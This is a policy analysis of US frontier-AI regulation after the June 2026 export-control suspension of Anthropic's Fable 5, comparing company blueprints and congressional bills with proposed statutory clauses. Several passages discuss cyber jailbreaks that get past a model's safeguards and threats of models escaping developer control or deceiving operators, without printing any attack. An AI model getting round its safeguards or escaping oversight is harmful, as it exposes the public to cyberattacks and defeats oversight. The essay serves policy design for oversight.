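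The department has often used is-informed letters to stop sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, sometimes before issuing a public rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of the June order unprecedented. One of the rules Lutnick cited covers military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* pointed out that he did not explain which such use the models made possible.

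Lawyers also disagree about whether using a model over the internet is an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if it amounts to a "release" of the technology. A Fable 5 user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the weights or source code. The export bureau's older opinions on cloud software also favor Anthropic. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy a model's abilities by distillation. But according to Harvard Law Review, the rules also exclude the machine-readable version of a program, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to the source code.

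Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government. He thought that controls on the weights fit the law well, and that some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they help someone build a cyberweapon. A ban on all foreign access would need more justification and would depend on whether Anthropic's safeguards worked. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted existing law went that far.

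No court has settled the question. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported that Legion, an Anthropic customer whose platform relied on Fable 5, sued on 23 June, arguing that the directive exceeded the export-control statute. A company can make that argument despite the exemption, but Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

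A general duty to submit models for approval would need a statute, as another Just Security article argued about the June executive order. Even a careful procedure would do little to constrain officials if they could override its result with a letter under export-control law, so Congress would also have to prevent that.

> 9. No agency may use another law to restrict access to a covered model because of the model's abilities unless it follows this procedure. Agencies may still bar named foreign customers.

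### OpenAI's review without a veto

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, OpenAI published its own design for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). It would first give CAISI permanent legal status, money, staff and classified computers. Once CAISI had enough capacity, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. CAISI would test their abilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not approve or block releases. The developer would make that decision, publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

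The law would set a deadline for CAISI. If CAISI missed it because it lacked staff, hardware or any other resource, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI also wants the federal law to replace state laws on the same risks, but its proposal would keep companies liable for severe harm and would not give them blanket protection from lawsuits.

This would suit OpenAI, which releases models often, because no official could delay a release and the company would deal with one federal regime instead of several state laws. The design also has merits for the public. Because the government couldn't block a model, it couldn't use a review to punish the developer, and a developer that ignored a bad result would have to do so openly.

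The Institute for Security and Technology, a research organization, objected that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity. A rough calculation supports this. If developers file one model every three weeks and each review takes four weeks, an average of 1.33 reviews are open. If filings arrive at random, more than one review is open 38% of the time and more than three about 5% of the time. CAISI would therefore often be late with one review team but rarely with three. Real filings will bunch more than random ones, especially if developers can gain from filing during a rush.

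The Institute for Security and Technology also worried that Congress could abolish the state laws at once, while CAISI would need years to develop the tests, leaving people protected by neither in the meantime. OpenAI leaves "severe risk" undefined and mentions liability only as a principle, although without a veto, enforcement would depend largely on the threat of lawsuits.

### Anthropic's power to block

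Anthropic published its framework eight days after OpenAI's and two days before receiving the letter. The framework proposes letting the government stop dangerous models, but presents the details as options that legislators can combine.

In the main option, an agency reads the developer's reports and those of an independent evaluator. It may act on four kinds of violation:

- the developer has not completed or published the required reports or evaluation;
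- the evaluator was not independent or qualified enough;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer's risk assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the safeguards on.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on deploying further covered models until the developer corrects the violation or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To prevent abuse, legislators could forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of risk and require it to sue for every remedy, except when a catastrophe is imminent. The agency could then act provisionally, but the measure would lapse after a set time unless a court upheld it. The agency would have to hold models with equivalent abilities to the same standard. Developers could challenge remedies through an expedited court process.

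Anthropic has interests here as well. It already publishes most of these reports, so a rival would have more work to do to comply. It was in court with the Pentagon, which had labeled it a supply-chain risk, so it had reason to want judges to review the administration's decisions. Unlike OpenAI, it would let states keep their laws unless Congress passed a federal regime at least as strict as Anthropic's strongest proposals.

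The fourth violation is the weak point because "significant risk" has no numerical threshold, and the agency can't rely on this violation unless a company or its evaluator has reported such a risk. If both underestimate the risk, officials can only challenge the evaluator's qualifications or access. Anthropic's suggestion to rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random would help. The framework also sets no waiting period before release, so the agency would often read a model's report after customers already had the model. The agency therefore can't miss a deadline, but it would often have to go to court after release.

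Both designs are better than a private letter. A sensible law could take the deadline and published findings from OpenAI's proposal, and the closed list of grounds and the court review from Anthropic's. It would also need a way to act on a serious jailbreak the same day, which CAISI would lack under OpenAI's proposal.

### Suspending a released model and letting it back

An emergency power has to work before anyone can hold a hearing, so its limits have to be in the text.

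> 10. The regulator may suspend a released model only after its own staff have used the reported failure to complete a listed harmful task that the baseline tools do not allow. During this test, they may order the developer to switch off the relevant function for up to 48 hours. Any order must describe the failure in enough detail for the developer to reproduce it and must restrict as few uses as possible. The developer's own staff may keep working on the model. A suspension ends after seven days unless a court extends it.
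>
> 11. A suspension also ends as soon as the model passes a retest on the failure named in the order. The regulator must run the retest within three days of a request and may not add conditions unrelated to that failure.

The sentence about staff addresses a problem Rozenshtein saw in the June directive. By shutting out Anthropic's foreign employees, the government may have barred some of the people who could fix the fault. Customers need protection too. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to find every internal tool and sales platform that used the models, and warned that switching to another model could require its own compliance review. A hospital can't do all of this on a Friday night, which is a good reason to switch off only one function where possible.

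After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that a regulator might use as a trigger. The scale combines the company's four criteria into a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). A jailbreak scores 0 if it gives attackers no ability beyond what tools available at the time already provide. For example, a jailbreak that found Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software, would have been serious in December 2021, when the flaw was new, but would score 0 now because every scanner detects it.

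The draft lets assessors raise the final level at their discretion but never lower it. This makes sense for a company deciding which report to handle first. But if the level legally triggered suspension, the rule would let an official suspend a model by raising a medium jailbreak to critical. The regulator should use only the calculated score, and its own staff should calculate it.

Clause 11 is stricter than what happened in June. The letter that lifted the last controls was based on Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious activity and work with the government on release protocols for current and future models, according to Cyber Security News (2026). Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed. These promises may all be useful, but a company whose product is off the market is under heavy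 pressure to accept whatever terms the government sets. If the government wants such promises, it should ask every developer for them in a general rule.

The fix can also block legitimate work. Alex Stamos, a security expert quoted in *Fable 6 The Return of the King*, predicted that stricter classifiers would make American models less useful for defensive work and push security start-ups towards Chinese ones. The post treats this as an exaggeration but agrees that the new safeguards blocked too much routine coding. A retest should therefore count how many harmless requests the new classifier blocks, as well as how many attacks.

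### A model filed on 1 March

Suppose a developer files a new hosted model on Monday 1 March 2027.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The developer files |
| 3 March | The regulator replies that the best internal test setup is missing |
| 5 March | The developer sends it, and the 28 days begin. The decision is due on 2 April |
| 26 March | The model has exploited 44 of 200 flaws, too close to the 20% limit to call. The regulator extends the deadline to 16 April and publishes the reason |
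| 9 April | The score is 150 of 600, which is above the limit, so the release depends on the safeguards |
| 14 April | The jailbreak teams have found nothing that breaches the safeguard clause, and the developer has passed the drill. The regulator allows the release and publishes its reasons |
| 19 April | The public gets the model |
| 26 April | A researcher reports a prompt that makes the model write attacks on one browser. The regulator sends the developer the full report and orders it to block all requests about browser security for up to 48 hours |
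| 27 April | The regulator's staff reproduce the attack and can't do so with the baseline tools. They suspend that function until 4 May at the latest |
| 30 April | The developer submits a new classifier and asks for a retest |
| 3 May | The model passes, and the function returns |

The first decision took 44 days from filing. If the exploit score had been clear, the regulator would have decided by 2 April. If the regulator had still been undecided after 16 April, the developer could have offered the model through its servers but could not have released the weights.

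Some customers lost one function for a week because of the jailbreak, and everyone else kept working. If the baseline tools had produced the same attack, the block would have ended on 27 April and the developer would have fixed the prompt in the ordinary way. A universal jailbreak that gave attackers a new ability would have justified suspending the whole model.

### 12 June under the same clauses

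Suppose Fable 5 had passed such a review before its launch. On Friday 12 June the regulator would have sent Anthropic the Amazon report itself, so both sides could argue about the same document. The regulator could also have ordered a 48-hour block on the relevant function.

That order would have been hard to write because Amazon's technique closely resembled an ordinary programming request. Mowshowitz argued in *AI #173* that nobody could reliably block such a technique without removing much of Fable 5's ability to code. Officials would have had to choose between leaving the technique available over the weekend and disabling the model's most popular use.

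By Sunday evening, testers could have tried Amazon's prompts on Fable 5 and several older models. If they had found what Anthropic later reported, any block would have ended and the model would have stayed on the market. If they had found that the technique gave access to Mythos 5's abilities, the regulator could have suspended Fable 5 at once. To extend the suspension beyond a week, it would have had to show a judge the evidence. Anthropic would have known it had to block the technique to get the suspension lifted. No public record shows when its new classifier was ready, so nobody can calculate how many of the 18 days this would have saved.

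The reported worry about Chinese access would have been handled separately, because clause 9 leaves the Commerce Department free to bar a named foreign customer.

Under this version, attackers might have had up to two more days with the technique if the officials' view of it was right. The regulator would also need testers on call at weekends. Anthropic said after the episode that it was setting up a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and a regulator with emergency powers needs a similar team.

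### What a week of delay costs

Dean Ball, who had proposed the competing private regulators, objected to the restrictions on 26 June. In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted, he argued that developers recover much of a model's enormous training cost in its first few months on the market, before competitors catch up and profits shrink. "Every week of delay is eating into the narrow window," he wrote. He added that investors are paying for $100 billion data centers because they expect a worldwide market, and would not do so to serve a hundred approved companies.

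Ball was about to join OpenAI, whose own model was then waiting for wider release, as he discussed in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. But the arithmetic is sound. Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 of the 153 days between its launch and Fable 5.2's, or about 12%.

But the cost of a delay depends heavily on whether competitors have to wait too. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and earns $100 million a week for 20 weeks, until a rival releases a better one. A four-week review that applies only to this model costs its developer $400 million. If the rival also has to wait four weeks, the developer still gets its 20 weeks of revenue and mainly loses interest on the training cost, about $8 million at 10% a year. The loss would be higher if foreign developers didn't wait. Even so, an unequal delay costs the developer far more than an equal one, and the delays in June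 were unequal.

A hasty release could also do harm. If a dangerous model would cause $20 billion of damage, reviews that cost $400 million each pay for themselves if they stop one such model for every 50 models examined. At $8 million each, stopping one in 2,500 is enough. Neither cost includes what users lose by waiting. If the model finds security flaws, they could suffer attacks it would have helped them prevent. Nobody knows how many dangerous releases a review would catch, but Ball's argument is much stronger against an open-ended wait than against a fixed month that applies to everyone.

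Waiting doesn't slow the developer's own research either. *Fables*, by longerramblings, cites the AI commentator Andrew Curran, who expected staged releases to widen the gap between the models that companies use internally and those the public can buy. A regulator could reduce both problems by testing a nearly finished model's abilities when the developer first gives it to its own staff. It would then only have to test the safeguards and quickly repeat the main tests on the final version. If the developer would have kept the model in-house for a month anyway, the review might not cost it any sales.

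## Checking the current proposals against these requirements

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI, all of which would let the government block a dangerous model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), written for the newsletter Transformer, ranked them by strength. But a strong law can still leave developers unsure what it requires, so it helps to test each bill's clarity with the same questions.

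### Ten questions

1. Coverage: can a developer tell before training whether the rules apply to it?
2. Criterion: does a public authority publish the condition that a model must meet?
3. Tests: are the test procedure and the pass mark fixed before a review begins?
4. Evaluator: does somebody whom the developer neither chose nor pays judge the model?
5. Deadline: is there a date for the decision, and a rule for what happens if officials miss it?
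6. Reasons: must a refusal or suspension name a ground from a published list?
7. Appeal: can the developer take the decision to somebody outside the agency?
8. Emergency: does an emergency order need a stated trigger, and does it end on a stated date?
9. Revision: can the agency change the numbers within months, and is a model already under review protected from the change?
10. Other laws: does the text stop officials from restricting the model under a different law?

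A proposal gets a "yes" if its own text settles the point, and "part" if it settles half of it or requires an agency to settle it later. It gets a "no" if it leaves the point to the company or to case-by-case judgment. A good score means only that the rules are clear, since a law could get ten yeses and still set its limits far too high.

### MONITOR: a license before release

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. In September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) praised the idea of putting truly independent monitors inside AI companies and wanted a law requiring all of the companies to have them.

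As Hashim and colleagues describe it, MONITOR would create a full licensing regime, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would run the evaluations, relying on private "independent verification organizations" to test the models. Hashim and colleagues add that this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does.

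MONITOR would put the approval power in a statute, so nobody would have to guess whether the review was voluntary. But its license requirement would also keep a new model off the market until somebody approved it, whereas Fable 5 was on the market until somebody acted against it. A missing criterion or deadline would therefore do more harm in MONITOR than in either of the other bills, and the first accounts of MONITOR mention neither criteria nor deadlines.

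### SAFE AI: government standards, after 18 months

Representatives Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) and Don Beyer (D) published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, could use them. Models would have to meet government safety standards. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed, in Hashim and colleagues' paraphrase, unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

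The sponsors also promised civil penalties, due process and a "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

The main problem is timing. The Commerce Secretary would get the emergency power to stop a model almost at once, but most of the other measures, including the standards for judging models, would begin only after 18 months. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, those measures would begin on 1 September 2028, and at the 2026 pace companies would release about 26 frontier models in between. The situation during those months would resemble that of June 2026, but it would be an improvement because the Secretary would have to point to a serious and immediate danger.

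SAFE AI is also the first bill to deal directly with the speed of AI development. CAISI could make a company set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, and could require specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

CAISI should start with bounds on inputs, because they would be much easier to enforce than bounds on capability growth. An inspector can count chips and computing hours, but nobody can yet measure growth in capabilities well enough for a legal limit, as the wide spread of METR's estimates for Anthropic showed. If a company were told to stay below a doubling, two analysts could disagree about whether it had complied.

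### FRONTIER: clear coverage and no federal pass mark

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July with five cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte as a formal cosponsor, though the two are still talking.

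The FRONTIER Act's July definitions are easy to apply. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in any later substantial modification. Two higher tiers depend on how much a developer and its affiliates spent on AI development over the previous 36 months. Unlike the states' revenue test, this spending test would also cover a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing.

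Under the FRONTIER Act, every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents. Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best* explains that outside checks would depend on the developer's size. For a large developer, an outside body would check only that the company follows the framework it has chosen. For a very large one, a licensed verifier would also judge whether its safety practices are adequate. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development or deployment of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

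The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* called the July version "still a visibility bill at heart". That is still largely true of the revision, in which Hashim and colleagues find no binding federal safety standards. A developer would know exactly whether the law covers it but very little about which practices count as adequate. Two licensed verifiers could disagree about the same practices, and no government standard would settle which was right.

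### Results

The rows for MONITOR and SAFE AI are based on Hashim and colleagues' account and the sponsors' announcements. FRONTIER's coverage score uses the July definitions. A question mark means these summaries, or the published descriptions of the other proposals, don't settle the point. A dash means the regime involves no such decision.

| | Coverage | Criterion | Tests | Evaluator | Deadline | Reasons | Appeal | Emergency | Revision | Other laws |
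|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current US practice | no | no | no | yes | no | no | part | no | no | no |
| State laws | yes | no | no | part | – | – | – | – | part | no |
| EU regime | part | part | no | part | – | yes | yes | part | part | no |
| OpenAI blueprint | part | no | part | yes | yes | – | – | – | ? | ? |
| Anthropic framework and draft bill | yes | part | no | part | – | yes | yes | yes | ? | part |
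| MONITOR | ? | part | ? | part | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| SAFE AI | ? | part | part | yes | ? | ? | ? | part | part | ? |
| FRONTIER | yes | no | no | part | – | ? | ? | part | ? | ? |
| ARI blueprint | yes | part | part | yes | no | part | yes | yes | part | ? |

Current practice gets its one "yes" because CAISI and the NSA don't work for the developers. However, they work for the administration that makes the decision, which is a separate weakness. Current practice gets a "part" for appeal because Legion, an Anthropic customer, tried to challenge the directive on the narrow ground that it went beyond the statute.

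The state laws have four dashes because no state official decides on a release. They have a "part" under evaluator because of Illinois's outside audits, which start in 2028.

The EU gets a "part" on this criterion because each company has to justify its risk tiers to the Commission, which can order a recall. Someone could fairly argue for a lower score, because companies choose their own tiers. EU law requires the Commission to give reasons for binding decisions and lets companies challenge them in court. However, nothing in the AI Act makes a recall order expire, and the Act leaves in place other laws that regulators can use to block AI services, as Italy's data-protection authority did with ChatGPT in 2023 under privacy law.

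The evidence for MONITOR's "part" rating on its criterion is thin. Hashim and colleagues single out FRONTIER as the bill without binding federal standards, which implies that MONITOR has some. The full text could resolve several of MONITOR's question marks either way.

SAFE AI's "yes" for its evaluators may be too generous. Government staff who work for years in a company's offices may come to see problems as the company does, and some will hope for jobs there. Rotating them every year would help. Placing five evaluators in each of six companies, at $400,000 a person, would also cost $12 million a year out of CAISI's current $15 million budget.

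### The score that divides Anthropic's critics and defenders

In October Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. An Anthropic spokesperson said it contained the proposals from the company's June framework. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a risk to the Commerce Department. The developer could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

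Anthropic gets the table's one "part" for other laws because of the word "only". Read literally, that word would have stopped the June directive unless officials could show an imminent risk of that size. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) objects to the same feature. He says the bill arguably makes it legally harder than it is today to keep a dangerous model off the market, and that Anthropic's business interests won out over its safety concerns.

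Hashim has a point about "imminent". The word suits an emergency order, which somebody has to justify within hours, but not an ordinary release decision. A model that could help someone start an epidemic next year poses no imminent risk on launch day, and by the time the risk is imminent, the model may be widely available. The limit on other laws is worth keeping, but with two thresholds: imminent harm for suspending a model without a hearing, and a failed test for refusing to release one.

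### Other blueprints

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), is the most complete proposal from outside Congress. It covers developers that have begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each developer would publish a safety framework covering five dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research, manipulation, and loss of control. The regulator would set minimum standards for the frameworks. Government examiners would check whether a company follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. Private verifiers could eventually take over only the check on whether the company follows its framework. The law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

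ARI's emergency power is the best-drafted of any proposal here. Only senior officials named in the statute could use it. An order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and would then stay in force for a fixed period while the court decided. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The restriction imposed by the Fable 5 letter lasted 18 days. Under ARI's rules the letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, would have expired at the same time on Monday unless government lawyers had gone to court with their evidence first.

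ARI's blueprint is looser about disputes. If the government and a developer disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, the blueprint would halt further development or deployment "until the dispute is resolved". It sets no deadline for resolving the dispute, so an official could stop a model just by continuing to disagree. The blueprint therefore gets a "no" for the deadline requirement.

ARI also wants standards that can never fall below the level of protection already reached. This would stop companies from quietly weakening their commitments. But a regulator that can't lower a standard has a reason to set the first one low, in case it turns out to be a mistake. It would be safer to let the regulator correct a limit if published evidence shows that the test was measuring the wrong thing.

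Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released a six-point framework on 7 October. It has no legislative text, so it has no row in the table. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a technical agency in the Commerce Department, would set the standards, including for open-source models. Government and outside groups would test models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm compliance. A committee aide suggested that government experts might test for help with biological and nuclear weapons while third parties checked whether models deceive their operators. Penalties would "come out during discussions". The framework is a considerable change from the bill for voluntary testing standards that Cantwell cosponsored earlier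 in the year.

ARI notes that Google has also published a federal blueprint. On the checklist, the industry testing body that Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed in July would do well on revision, because it could change a test quickly. Its score for the criterion would depend on whether a federal agency had to approve its rules.

All three bills would provide the statute that Just Security considered necessary to impose a general duty to submit models, but such a statute could still authorize ad hoc decisions.

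### What the drafts leave to an agency

None of the three bills, as described, contains a test with a pass mark. MONITOR and SAFE AI leave setting one to the Commerce Department, and FRONTIER leaves most of that work to companies and their verifiers. Delegating the work isn't a flaw in itself, since Congress couldn't revise a test every few months.

Delegating standards to an agency postpones them if the agency can use its powers before it has written the rules. In its comments on OpenAI's blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology cites a law Congress passed in 2022 that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents. Four years later, the government still had not settled which incidents companies must report. That delay means missing reports, but a similar delay under a licensing law would mean either that nobody could release a model or that officials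 approved each one by their own criteria.

By this measure, FRONTIER avoids most of the problem because it requires little of the agency. The exception is its emergency power, which depends on how "imminent catastrophic risk" is defined. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the June draft, unlike the state laws, did not require the deaths or damage to come from a single incident. If that wording survived, officials could count the combined damage from thousands of small frauds as a catastrophe.

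SAFE AI postpones the ad hoc problem for 18 months and could then largely solve it. MONITOR would solve it only if the regulator published its standards before the first application arrived. A short section would improve either bill:

> Within 120 days of this Act, the regulator must publish a test, a pass mark and a release criterion for each listed danger. Until it has published all three for a danger, it may block or suspend a model over that danger only if its own staff have used the model to complete a harmful task that is listed in the Schedule and cannot be completed with the baseline tools. No official may restrict a model over a listed danger under any other law.

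The regulator could meet the 120-day deadline by issuing the first numbers as an interim rule and taking comments afterwards. If it missed the deadline, it would still have a narrow power that developers could understand. Congress would have to write the Schedule itself. That is feasible for cyberattacks, where breaking into an updated browser is an obvious first entry. A list for biology would need a classified part.

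### Objections to any approval power

OpenAI's proposal would require developers to let the government examine new models, but would not give the government a veto. The White House and some congressional Republicans prefer voluntary standards. The worry about a veto is that an official will use it against companies the administration dislikes, and that even an honest official will lean toward delay, because officials get more blame for a disaster than for a delay.

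Both fears are reasonable, but, as Sexton pointed out, officials already have a veto. ARI describes the administration as "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". A law that creates no new approval power would leave the export-control letter in place. People who oppose approval therefore have the most reason to insist on the tenth question and to support a fixed list of grounds for using any power officials keep.

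A second complaint is that the June draft's audits and data-sharing could put trade secrets at risk. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported this warning from Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group. Leading companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors, so they evidently think they can manage the risk when they choose the auditor. If a regulator assigns the auditor, the companies will want the law to include confidentiality duties and penalties for leaks.

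Andrew Freedman, who cofounded the group Fathom, raised a deeper objection in a statement supporting FRONTIER, published by Capitol Releases. He said the technology is hard to measure and changes faster than law, so Congress should rely on competing verifiers who answer for real-world outcomes rather than try to write perfect, permanent rules. This could work well for common harms such as fraud, where a careless verifier's clients would soon have worse records than others'. But catastrophes are so rare that a verifier could pass every model for ten years without examining any of them and still have a spotless record. For the worst dangers, somebody has to set the pass mark before there are outcomes to measure.

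### Objections that the bills are too weak

On 16 September a coalition including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund wrote to the Senate's leaders. The letter, which ARI (2026) published, asked for binding safety standards written by the government instead of companies, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. SAFE AI appears to meet all three demands. FRONTIER fails the first, and it takes the approach that CSIS saw emerging as a consensus, in which companies write and publish their own safety frameworks.

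FRONTIER's defenders could answer that published frameworks are what exists today, and that having a verifier judge their adequacy goes further than any state law. That is a decent argument for the next year or so, but the arrangement would be a poor permanent one because the verifiers' opinions would slowly become the real standard without anyone having published it. The bill could fix this by requiring verifiers to publish the grounds for their opinions and CAISI to turn them into a common criterion every year.

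State law used to be the most divisive subject. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed but worse than nothing, because it would have overridden so many state laws. The July FRONTIER Act narrowed the override to three specific functions, and none of the current three bills overrides stronger state laws. This gives developers less certainty, since a company that follows the federal rules could still break a stricter California rule. ARI's compromise would reduce that uncertainty by letting compliance with the federal rules also satisfy any equivalent or weaker state rule.

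Hashim and colleagues' main complaint about SAFE AI is the 18-month wait. Starting every duty at once would be a mistake, because CAISI doesn't yet have enough staff to test models in every company. But only the duties that depend on a finished test have to wait. Incident reports, published frameworks and access for evaluators need no new science and could begin within 60 or 90 days.

### The position in Congress

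As of 5 December 2026, none of the three bills had become law or come close, and MONITOR was only two days old. SAFE AI was still a discussion draft, and Beyer said in November that the sponsors were seeking comments on it and working with the relevant committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by 17 September, but none had reached the House floor.

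In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune said he was working on a separate AI bill, without Cantwell. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, in a draft that would also have overridden state laws. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, wants a role for "independent judges" and an end to the patchwork of state laws.

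Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 expires, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control the next Congress, which should help Schiff and Trahan get hearings and could make Cantwell a committee chair. To enact a bill, Democrats would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto, and Maloy is the only Republican sponsoring any of the three current bills.
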